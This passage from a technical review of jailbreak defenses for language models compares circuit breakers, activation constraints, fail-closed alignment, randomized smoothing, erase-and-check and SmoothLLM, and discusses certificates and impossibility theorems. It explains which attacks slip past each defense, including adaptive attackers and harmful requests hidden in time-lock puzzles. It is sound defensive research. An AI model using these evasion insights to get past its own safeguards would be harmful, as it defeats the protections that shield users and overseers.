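| Model | Attack success: original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary | Overrefusal: original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 9.0% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 34.8% | 14.8% |
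| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.2% | 11.0% | 13.7% | 8.2% | 31.1% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 12.8% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 45.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.0% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 4.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% |

X-Boundary was slightly less robust than circuit breakers in every model but caused far less overrefusal. It barely lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. It was much less effective on two small reasoning models, where the strongest multi-turn attack still succeeded 34.0% and 43.5% of the time.

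In an ablation on Qwen2.5 7B that added the ingredients one at a time, the erasure made the model robust and the separation loss made refusal more selective. Adding multi-turn conversations to the erasure data cut the strongest attack's success rate from 63.0% to 15.5%. Adding borderline safe examples to the retention data reduced average overrefusal from 31.1% to 19.4%. Adding the separation loss reduced overrefusal further, to 11.9%, but the strongest attack's success rate rose to 17.5%.

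Lu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument based on optimal transport, which studies the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two sets of points is the smallest average distance that the points must travel to turn one set into the other. Draw two random samples of m representations each, and call the expected distance between them Var_m. If all the representations lie in n balls of radius Δ, then

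Var_m ≤ 48Δ for every m ≤ n/(2Δ)².

With two balls of radius 0.01, for example, the bound is 0.48 for samples of up to 5,000. Tighter clusters give more consistent samples, which Lu and colleagues expect to make learning faster. Training converged about 26% faster on Llama and 18% faster on Qwen, judged by a loss threshold they chose for each model. But this argument is about training speed and doesn't imply a wider margin or fewer jailbreaks. Moving two clusters apart also doesn't necessarily make either one tighter.

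### Keeping activations inside a region

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) offer a different account of jailbreaks, in which a model recognizes harm only within a limited region of activation space and a jailbreak works by leaving that region. They compared the activations of more than 30,000 harmless prompts, harmful prompts and jailbreaks in Vicuna 7B. The harmful prompts that the model refused formed a compact group, and jailbreaks lay outside it, often away from the harmless prompts too.

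To estimate the region's size, they shifted the activations of harmful prompts by a distance r in random directions and recorded how often the model still resisted. They placed the edge at the distance where resistance fell fastest. This drop came between r = 10 and r = 20 in the earliest layer and at greater distances in deeper layers.

This probably overestimates the margin by a lot, since random steps rarely point toward the nearest part of the boundary. If the boundary were flat, a random step in 4,096 dimensions would have to be about 64 times as long as the shortest step that crosses it, so the nearest crossing would be only 0.16 to 0.31 away.

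Their defense changes each coordinate x of the activations in selected layers to

x′ = α·tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ,

where μ is an average taken from harmful prompts. With μ = 0, α = 5 and β = 0.2, a value of 1 becomes 0.99, while 10 becomes 4.8 and no value can exceed 5. Ordinary coordinates barely change, and extreme ones move back towards the usual range. The steepest slope of this function is αβ, so if αβ is at most 1, the step never increases the distance between two activations. The method leaves the model's weights alone. An automated search picks the layers and the values of α and β that block the most attacks while changing the fewest layers.

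Gao and colleagues report that the defense stopped more than 98% of attacks on average, but results varied widely on Vicuna 7B. There, it stopped every optimized suffix, the type of attack used to tune it, but only 44%, 58% and 76% of three other types. On Llama 2 7B, it stopped 92% to 100% of each type. The defense slightly improved the quality of Vicuna's ordinary answers, but the main experiments did not test for overrefusal.

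After the defense, all the jailbreak activations fell within the region occupied by harmful prompts, compared with fewer than 40% before. So the method moves activations as intended. But the search chose α and β by how many attacks they stopped, not from the measured distances, so the result doesn't show that the measured edge explains the method's success. A comparison with other ways of limiting activations by the same amount would be a better test.

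### Adding independent ways to refuse

Chat models often stop refusing when someone erases one direction from their activations, even if several directions can trigger refusal. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) apply the safety engineering principle that a partial failure should leave a system locked rather than open. They train models to have several refusal mechanisms, so that suppressing one leaves the others working.

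Training runs for ten rounds. In round k, they find a direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model and add it to the list of those already found. They then remove all of them from the model's activations h on harmful prompts:

h → h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are unit vectors at right angles that span the listed directions. With these directions erased, they train the model to refuse anyway:

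min_θ E_harmful[−log p_θ(refusal | x, directions erased)] + λ·E_harmless[KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ)].

The second term keeps the model close to the original, p₀, on harmless prompts. Since the model can't use its old refusal directions, training has to produce a new refusal mechanism in each round.

This makes the boundary more complex in that the decision uses more features. Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation's component along any of four perpendicular directions is above a threshold, and a harmful prompt exceeds all four thresholds by 3. An attacker has to bring every component down, so the nearest answered point is √(4·3²) = 6 away, compared with 3 for a model with one direction. The boundary now has corners, but the score need not be steeper, since the maximum of several functions with Lipschitz constant 1 also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The risk is more overrefusal. If ten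 independent mechanisms each wrongly refused 1% of harmless prompts, together they would refuse 9.6%, so the harmless term in the loss would have to prevent more wrongful refusals.

Coalson and Hong compared their method with four others on five chat models. The table shows results averaged over the models, with attack success also averaged over six types of attack.

| Training | Attack success | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
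|---|---|---|
| Original models | 28.4% | 92.4% |
| Examples of recovering from a harmful start | 11.1% | 58.8% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 4.5% | 46.4% |
| Adversarial training on activations | 2.1% | 61.2% |
| Refusing with one direction erased | 3.3% | 59.6% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 79.6% |

Models with fail-closed alignment answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, including ordinary instructions. Their small advantage in attack success over models with adversarial training on activations could be due to chance (p = 0.051), but the difference in compliance with harmless prompts is large. Part of that difference may come from the training data, which included 200 other prompts from XSTest.

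The most informative experiment changed only the number of directions erased during training. For the first version of Llama 3 8B, each round of training erased all the directions found so far. For the second, each round erased only the newest. Both versions learned several directions that could trigger refusal. After all ten directions were erased from the finished models, attack success was only 1% for the first version but 97% for the second. On Gemma 2 2B, erasing all the directions during training also cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts to about a fifth, while compliance changed by no more than about three percentage points.

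This is good evidence that redundancy causes the robustness. It doesn't show whether margin or smoothness contributes, because Coalson and Hong didn't measure how far prompts lay from the refusal boundary. Some of the new mechanisms also remain unexplained, because the last five directions were hardly active on any prompt. Jailbreaks weakened the first five by different amounts and never suppressed all five.

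The protection varied by model when an attacker could write the start of the response. Average attack success across models and lengths of supplied text fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama 3 8B still gave harmful responses at least 83.5% of the time. Having several mechanisms for refusing a prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will start refusing partway through an answer.

### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

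The min–max objective defines robustness by the worst prompt in A(x). A test with a fixed list of attacks checks only a few prompts in that set, so it can't overestimate the worst case and may greatly underestimate it. Training can move the boundary away from the listed prompts but leave it close to the original request in other directions.

Circuit breakers can stop one type of attack but fail against others. In tests by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, optimized suffixes never succeeded against a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers, but prompts generated by a diffusion language model succeeded on 92% of requests, and random changes to the text succeeded on 59%.

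The strength of an attack matters as much as its type. Akhondzadeh and colleagues and Coalson and Hong both tested latent adversarial training on Llama 3 8B with an attack in which a second model keeps revising the request. The attack succeeded 56% of the time in one study and 5.5% in the other. The two teams used different requests and judges, and the attack also succeeded more often against the original model in the first study (70%) than in the second (18.5%). Comparing attack success rates across papers is therefore a poor way to rank defenses.

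An adaptive attacker knows which defense is in place and designs the attack around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defenses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore tests each defense with a search that targets the quantity the defense computes. For fail-closed alignment, such a search might look for prompts that suppress all the refusal directions together. Coalson and Hong optimized three of their six attacks against each trained model, which is a harder test than reusing old prompts, but those attacks didn't target the new directions specifically.

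Some trained models hold up against an attacker that learns. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Fixed templates succeeded against the original model 12.2% of the time, while the trained attacker succeeded 94% of the time. After activation consistency training, the fixed templates succeeded 4.5% of the time and a newly trained attacker 1% (95% confidence interval 0–6%). This is much stronger evidence of robustness than the fixed templates alone could give, although an attacker with a different method or more training might still succeed.

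## Certificates and impossibility theorems

Testing can't rule out an attack that nobody tried, no matter how many attacks a model survives. A certificate can, within limits, because it proves that a defined set of edits cannot change a decision, or can change it only with bounded probability. Impossibility theorems instead prove that certain defenses must fail somewhere. Both kinds of result depend heavily on their assumptions.

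### Voting over noisy copies

The |f(x)|/L guarantee needs a smoother classifier than ordinary training provides. Randomized smoothing gets around this by building a smooth classifier out of any existing one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee for the standard version. Take an input x, make many copies, and add random bell-curve (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The original classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier outputs the most common label. With two classes, if the winning label has probability p under the noise, no change to x shorter than

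σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the certified radius is about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that labels 99% of the noisy copies of x "refuse". An attacker's change to x shifts all the copies together. The shift does the most damage if the 1% labeled "answer" are the copies farthest in the direction of the shift, behind a flat boundary perpendicular to it. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from x. A shift of 0.5, or one standard deviation, leaves Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 91%, of the copies on the "refuse" side. The vote ties only when the shift reaches 2.33 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16, which puts the center of the copies on the boundary. Any other classifier with the same 99% keeps at least as many "refuse" votes under the same shift.

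Smoothing is therefore another way to obtain the radius |f(x)|/L. Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, which is 2 here, so dividing its value of 2.33 by 2 gives the same radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes the effect as smoothing out jagged regions of the boundary. If the boundary is already flat, smoothing leaves it in place, and the certified radius equals the exact margin.

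This is the clearest proof that a smoother classifier can be more robust, but smoothing lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% provably stayed correct under any change of length up to 0.5. With σ = 1, its ordinary accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% of images provably stayed correct under any change of length up to 3.0.

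The result also fits the earlier finding that resistance to random noise is weak evidence of a large margin. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 32, yet if the classifier gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies of x, the certified radius is only 1.16. The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, so the original classifier may still make errors much closer to x.

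Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the operator estimates it from a sample of noisy copies of the input. Even if every copy gets the same label, 100 copies certify a radius of only 0.75 at 99.9% confidence with σ = 0.5. Certifying a radius of 1.9 under the same conditions takes 100,000 copies.

### Why tokens need a different kind of noise

A token is an entry in a list, so adding 0.3 to it is meaningless. Developers could add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings instead, but the certified radius would then be a distance in embedding space. If replacing one token moves its embedding by 1, a radius of 1.16 covers one replacement but not 20, which move the prompt by √20, or about 4.5. Inserting a single word at the beginning moves the prompt even farther, because it shifts every later token by one position and so changes almost every coordinate.

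Certificates for text therefore use other kinds of noise, such as deleting tokens or changing characters, and most of them measure the size of an attack by the number of edits.

### Erasing what an attacker added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which needs no random noise. It runs a safety filter on the prompt and on versions with up to d tokens erased. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

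If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P, one of the erased versions is P itself, so the system catches the attack whenever the filter recognizes P as harmful. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful prompts, which was 92% for a filter built on Llama 2 and 100% on 120 test prompts for DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. The guarantee holds whichever tokens the attacker adds. It doesn't cover attacks that replace or delete words in the request itself, because P is then no longer among the erased versions.

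The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a suffix of up to d tokens, the system needs d extra checks. For one block anywhere in an n-token prompt, it needs about nd. If the tokens can be scattered throughout the prompt, it has to check every subset of up to d tokens, which is about 18 million subsets for a 50-token prompt when d is six. With DistilBERT, checking blocks of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, while checking up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

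One flagged version is enough to flag the whole prompt, so every extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. "How do I steal second base?" is harmless, but erasing the end leaves "How do I steal". Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts to prevent such mistakes. Both filters still passed at least 97% of safe prompts in the suffix test.

### Certificates that assume a fragile attack

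In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted voting to chatbots after noticing that randomly changing 10% of the characters in an optimized suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and collects the chatbot's responses. A judge labels each response as harmful or safe, and the system returns a response whose label matches the majority.

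The guarantee assumes that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. Let α be the probability that a noisy copy gets a safe response. The defense then succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where t is the number of safe responses and runs from N/2, rounded up, to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Take a 240-character prompt that ends in a 100-character suffix, and change 24 characters at random. At least six of the changes land in the suffix 97.8% of the time. If k = 6, then α = 0.978, and a vote over 10 copies fails less than once in 40 million tries.

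This certificate covers any attack that is fragile enough, whereas erase-and-check covers a set of edits. A fluent rewrite that still makes sense with a few typos may not be fragile enough, and then the formula gives no guarantee. The method also needs N chatbot responses for each prompt, and Robey and colleagues report a modest loss of quality on ordinary tasks.

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that attack success declines gradually. For one combination of model, attack and noise, they fitted the success rate after k changes as

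0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. This multiplies the bound on α by 1 − ε. With the prompt above, k = 6 and ε = 0.05, α is at least 0.929, and a vote over 10 copies fails at most about twice in 100,000 tries. The computing cost and the loss of utility are the same as for SmoothLLM, because only the analysis has changed.

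The new assumption is more realistic, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from a fitted curve that averages over many attack prompts, which can hide attacks that voting doesn't stop. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every attack succeeds on 5% of its noisy copies, in which case voting stops nearly all of them, or that one attack in 20 succeeds on all of its copies, in which case voting doesn't stop that attack. They also exclude attackers who adapt to the defense, and someone who optimized a suffix to survive typos would probably raise ε.

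### Hiding tokens, and an error in the proof

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (February 2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues hide tokens instead of corrupting characters. Each copy of the prompt keeps the system prompt and a random selection of the user's tokens. They also train the model to decide from these incomplete prompts whether to refuse, so that the noise does less damage.

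The certificate covers replacing up to r of the user's n tokens. If a copy keeps k tokens, the probability that it contains none of the replaced ones is

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

Those copies look the same before and after the attack, so the attack can affect only the remaining share, 1 − ρ.

Cheng and colleagues reported a median certified radius of eight replaced tokens when each copy kept 70% of the tokens. Optimized suffixes succeeded 1.2% of the time, down from 84.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 67.9%, almost the same as when copies kept 90% of the tokens. Certification used 100,000 copies per prompt and about 450 GPU-hours in total.

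The certified radii don't follow from the proof, however. The theorem requires the winning label's lead in the vote to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the last step of the proof gives a threshold of 2 − 2ρ. At 70% retention and one replaced token, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, but its maximum is 1. The certificate fails in this case because the replaced token appears in 70% of the copies, which is enough for the attacker to win the vote if the model complies whenever that token is present.

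With the correct condition, the method certifies nothing unless each copy hides more than half of the tokens. When each copy keeps 10% of the tokens, the method can certify at most six replacements, but the reported median was 28. MMLU accuracy at that setting was 34.2%, and guessing would score about 25%. The measured fall in attack success doesn't depend on the theorem, so it is still experimental evidence.

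### Repairing the prompt after the noise

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a form of smoothing that corrupts each copy of the prompt and then repairs it, for example by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or summarizing it. The chatbot responds to the repaired copies, and the system refuses unless more than half of the responses comply. If they do, the chatbot answers the original prompt, so the corruption doesn't damage the answer.

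Their guarantee is a condition on α, the probability that the chatbot refuses a single processed copy. To refuse with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ε = 0.05 and 10 copies, the formula requires α to be at least 0.89, which is stricter than necessary because an exact calculation gives about 0.70. For the faster version with two copies, the formula requires a probability above 1, so it gives no guarantee for that version.

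The condition doesn't specify any set of edits. To connect it to the amount of noise, Lin and colleagues assume α rises by at least L per unit of noise, and call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change, and this argument needs a minimum rate. As with SmoothLLM, the guarantee depends on the attack being fragile. Ten copies took 7.7 seconds per prompt, and one took 0.7 seconds.

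### Certificates for whole conversations

An attacker gets several chances in a conversation. If a model stays safe with probability at least p on every turn, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ, so a 95% guarantee per turn falls to 60% over ten turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) gives a tighter bound. It groups the states of a conversation into clusters and bounds the risk on turns that stay within a cluster separately from the risk on turns that move to another. In the paper's example, a worst-case probability of 0.9 per turn guarantees a probability of only 0.12 over 20 turns. If 17 of those turns stay within a cluster at 0.98 and three change clusters at 0.7, the guarantee doubles to 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.24.

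The certificate covers messages that each differ from a reference message by up to five characters. GPT-4o's certified safety probability was 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten. Llama 2 7B's was 0.36 over five turns and 0.02 over 20. The method audits a model without changing it, so it doesn't reduce the model's utility. One audit takes about 2.5 hours on a single A100 data-center GPU.

These figures depend partly on sampling. The bound must be computed from the worst state and the worst edit, and 100 samples per cluster can miss both. Liu and colleagues also built the clusters from safe conversations, so an attacker might steer a conversation into states that the clusters don't represent.

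### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Certificates based on edit distance don't cover rewrites that freely change a request's wording but keep its meaning. Turning a request into a story may replace every token, which puts the new prompt far outside any certified radius. Erasing tokens from the story doesn't recover the original request either.

Paraphrases would be a sensible choice of noise. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses them by voting over transformed prompts that keep their meaning, and reports a better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance than earlier defenses. But this is hard to turn into a certificate, because the proofs above depend on calculating how much the noisy copies of two prompts overlap. If two wordings of a request always led to the same distribution of paraphrases, the vote would be the same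 for both. When a language model writes the paraphrases, nobody knows how to bound the difference between the two distributions for every possible rewording.

Lin and colleagues compared several of these defenses in one experiment. The table shows their results averaged over four models (three for optimized suffixes). The semantic and disrupt-and-rectify rows show results for the versions that learned which transformation to apply.

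| Defense | Attack success: optimized suffixes | Attack success: a second model rewrites the request | Attack success: combined strategies | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 49.5% | 58.8% | 49.9% |
| Erase-and-check | 3.4% | 5.5% | 31.3% | 29.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 7.1% | 29.0% | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| Semantic smoothing | 1.5% | 16.0% | 33.5% | 45.3% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0.3% | 11.0% | 27.0% | 47.4% |

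Every defense worked well against suffixes but much less well against the combined strategies. Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM also made the models follow far fewer ordinary instructions. The original papers reported smaller losses, though they used different tests. Repairing or paraphrasing the copies avoided most of this loss, but neither method has a certificate for the rewritten attacks it stopped.

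### The defense trilemma

In April 2026, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that one kind of defense always leaves a gap. They consider a rewriter D that changes prompts before the model sees them. Let f(x) score how harmful the model's response to x is, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold τ. A developer might want the rewriter to have three properties:

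- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Preserved utility: D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

No rewriter can have all three properties if f is continuous, the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece), and some prompts score below τ and others above it.

A continuous path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one shows the idea of the proof. The score starts below τ and ends above it, so there is a first point z where it equals τ. Every point before z is safe, so D leaves it unchanged. Because D is continuous, the rewrites of these points approach D(z) as the points approach z. The rewrites are the points themselves, so D(z) = z. The rewritten prompt therefore still scores exactly τ, which isn't below the threshold, so D isn't complete.

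The full proof makes the same argument with open and closed sets instead of a path. The team checked the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They also proved that slightly weaker requirements don't help much. If D may reword safe prompts but changes their scores by at most ε, some prompt still scores at least τ − ε after rewriting. If a random rewriter's average score varies continuously and equals f(x) on safe prompts, its average at z is exactly τ, so either all its rewrites of z score τ or some score higher.

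A single point on the threshold is a small failure. To get a larger one, Bhatt and colleagues limit how fast things can change. If f has Lipschitz constant L and the distance between two prompts grows by a factor of at most K under D, then

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK·‖x − z‖.

With L = 2 and K = 1, every prompt within 0.05 of z scores at least τ − 0.1 after D rewrites it, so D can't push prompts near z far below the threshold τ.

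Some prompts even stay above τ after D moves them, if harm rises steeply enough near z. Let ℓ be the most the score changes per unit of distance that D moves a prompt. Since D leaves z in place, it moves a prompt at distance t from z by at most (K + 1)t and lowers its score by at most ℓ(K + 1)t. Suppose ℓ = K = 1 and the score rises by 5 per unit of distance in some direction. A prompt 0.1 away in that direction has a score 0.5 above τ, and D can lower that score by at most 0.2.

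This stronger result applies only to rewriters that move prompts in directions where harm changes slowly. If D moves prompts in the direction where harm falls fastest, ℓ is as large as the slope, and the theorem no longer predicts any unsafe region.

Their experiment shows how much this matters. They arranged GPT-3.5 Turbo prompts on a grid according to how indirect each prompt was and how strongly it invoked authority. Of the 82 filled cells, 66 were unsafe. They designed one rewriter to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction of falling harm. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe under this rewriter, and all three did. They also tried rewriters that could jump to a safer cell. 55 cells stayed unsafe with jumps of one grid step, and none did with jumps of eight. The theorem doesn't cover these rewriters, because they aren't continuous.

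### Smoother scores and wider gray zones

As a corollary, smoothing the score increases the minimum size of the band of prompts that barely count as safe, those scoring between τ − ε and τ. A score with Lipschitz constant L needs a distance of at least ε/L to rise by ε, so any path from below the band to the threshold must travel at least that far inside it. For ε = 0.1, this minimum distance is 0.01 when L = 10 and 0.1 when L = 1. In d dimensions, the band's guaranteed minimum volume is proportional to (1/L)ᵈ, so halving L multiplies it by 2ᵈ.

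Smoothness can still help robustness, because a smoother score also keeps clearly harmful prompts farther from safe ones. But a smooth score can't have a wide margin on both sides with only a thin strip of doubtful cases between them. Bhatt and colleagues recommend reducing L because this may shrink the region that stays unsafe after rewriting, but they note that a smoother score spreads vulnerabilities over wider regions, although these are easier to monitor.

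### How much a prompt on the threshold matters

The theorem covers only a continuous rewriter placed in front of a model. Bhatt and colleagues list what it leaves out: safety training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists and other defenses that switch abruptly, filters on the output, ensembles of defenses, human review, thresholds that adapt, and systems that reject or redirect some prompts. Most practical safeguards are on that list. A system that refuses every prompt scoring τ or more is outside the theorem's scope because its behavior changes abruptly at the threshold. In the one-dimensional case where f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, mapping every x ≥ 0.5 to 0 leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe.

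Real prompts also don't form a connected space, because they are separate strings of tokens. Bhatt and colleagues reply, correctly, that a continuous function can always fit a finite set of observed scores, but the point z on such a function may not correspond to any text.

They also prove a version for finite sets, which doesn't require continuity. If a rewriter D leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must map two different prompts to the same output. To see why, let u be an unsafe prompt. Its rewrite D(u) is safe, so D leaves D(u) unchanged, and both u and D(u) map to D(u). This hardly limits refusal, where the goal is to treat many harmful requests alike.

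Even where the theorem applies, its importance depends on where the developer sets τ. If responses become harmful only at a score of 0.6, a developer can set τ = 0.5, and the unavoidable prompt at 0.5 gets a harmless response. The drawback is that the rewriter also changes harmless prompts scoring between 0.5 and 0.6. Bhatt and colleagues make the same point with GPT-5 mini, whose highest score was 0.5. At τ = 0.5 it had no unsafe region, so the theorem didn't apply. Like the refusal-escape trade-off, the trilemma rules out a perfect defense but not a very good one.

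### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to derive a different limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their argument concerns filters outside the model, including ones that refuse abruptly, so it covers cases that the trilemma leaves out.

Ball and colleagues' impossibility result for prompt filters relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a set amount of computation. Suppose that a filter has one second to check each prompt and the model has a minute to respond. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, but the model can solve the puzzle and answer the request. Improving the filter's design doesn't help as long as it has too little computing time. Ball and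 colleagues also describe a setting in which filtering the output is intractable.

The result assumes that suitable puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved. It also shows only that some models have no efficient prompt filter. A given chatbot may be unable to solve such a puzzle, or may solve it, recognize the hidden request, and refuse. A developer could also give the filter as much computing power as the model, at a much higher cost.

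Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't be enough and that judgment has to be part of the model. Detectors that read a model's activations partly meet this requirement, since they can look for signs of harm after the model has decoded the request. The theorem doesn't show how often ordinary filters fail on typical jailbreaks, most of which don't involve cryptography.

### Statistical limits

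Two earlier arguments treat jailbreaks as a matter of probability. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a harmful one. Let w be the weight of the harmful component. A prompt acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. If each sentence is eᵝ times as likely under the harmful component, then after n sentences the odds in favor of that component are

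w/(1 − w) × e^(βn).

If w is one in a million and β = 1, a prompt of 14 sentences brings the odds to about even. Reducing w to one in a trillion raises this to only 28 sentences. Training that makes harmful behavior rarer without removing it therefore lengthens the required prompt only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/w. Wolf and colleagues also suggest that training on human feedback might make the two components easier to tell apart, which would raise β and shorten the prompt.

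The conclusion depends on the model behaving like such a mixture. Safety training could instead teach it to refuse after a long run of harmful text, so that more evidence of harm would make an answer less likely. Developers can also limit the length of prompts or screen for unusual ones.

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) uses a form of concentration of measure. It represents the model's behavior on a harmful prompt as a point in a high-dimensional space of probability distributions over responses, and divides that space into a harmful region and a safe one. If the harmful region isn't negligible and the points are spread out widely enough, most safe points lie close to it. An attacker who can modestly shift the model's output distribution can then usually move it into the harmful region.

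This argument has the same weak point as the theorems about image classifiers. Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier can exist when the data occupy small, well-separated regions, and safety training might likewise concentrate a model's behavior deep inside the safe region. Su and colleagues used their analysis to modify the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback to favor safe responses more strongly, and reported fewer successful jailbreaks with no loss of general quality.

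## The cost in overrefusal

Moving the refusal boundary to stop more attacks also increases overrefusal. At the extreme, a model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. How much overrefusal increases depends on how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are, compared with how far an attacker can move a harmful prompt.

### What a safety buffer costs

Suppose a model gives every prompt a harm score and refuses when the score is above a threshold t. Scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at −2 for harmless prompts and +2 for harmful ones. The developer is willing to miss 5% of harmful prompts. Since 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, t = 2 − 1.645 = 0.355. That threshold is 2.355 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so the model refuses about 0.9% of harmless prompts.

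Now suppose attackers can reword any harmful prompt to lower its score by 1 without changing its purpose. At the old threshold, the model would miss 26% of harmful prompts. To bring the miss rate back to 5%, the developer has to lower the threshold to −0.645, which raises overrefusal to about 8.8%.

If the averages were −4 and +4 instead, the same attack would raise overrefusal from about one in 10 billion to about four in 100 million. In general,

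overrefusal = 1 − Φ(G − δ − 1.645),

where G is the gap between the two averages and δ is how far attackers can lower a score, both in standard deviations. Only G − δ matters, so an attack that lowers scores by 1 costs as much as moving the two classes closer together by 1.

A smoother score doesn't automatically reduce this overrefusal, because scaling all the scores down shrinks the gap, the spread and the attacker's reach by the same factor. Smoothing helps only if it shrinks the attacker's reach by a larger factor than the gap.

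Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push across. In the example, the first threshold gives a natural error of 5% on harmful prompts and a boundary error of 21%. Lowering the threshold cuts these to 0.4% and 4.6%, but raises the natural error on harmless prompts from 0.9% to 8.8%.

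Their own example is more extreme. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows every stripe makes no errors without an attack, but an attacker who can move inputs by ε can change all of its answers. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is the equivalent of a model that refuses everything. It is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower error rate under attack.

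Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES, which adds a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty grows with the largest difference between the classifier's output on an input and its output on any nearby input. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so it favors similar outputs on nearby inputs whether or not they are right. The developer sets the penalty's weight, and on the striped problem a large enough weight produces the classifier that always gives the same answer.

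### When no classifier can avoid the cost

A better-shaped boundary can't help if an attacker can make a harmful prompt and a harmless one look identical. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses this fact to calculate the lowest error that any classifier can achieve under attack. The method pairs examples from one class with examples from the other when an attacker could turn both into the same input. It forms as many pairs as possible, using each example at most once. A classifier gets at most one member of each pair right, so with 100 examples of each class, 12 pairs mean at least 12 errors in 200, or 6%. The paper proves that the largest possible set of pairs gives exactly the lowest achievable error.

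They also solved the case where each class follows a bell curve. With averages of −2 and +2, the lowest possible average error is 2.3% without an attack and 15.9% if attackers can move examples of either class by 1. Jailbreakers move only harmful prompts, which lowers the second figure to 6.7%. These limits apply to every classifier, however smooth or complex its boundary.

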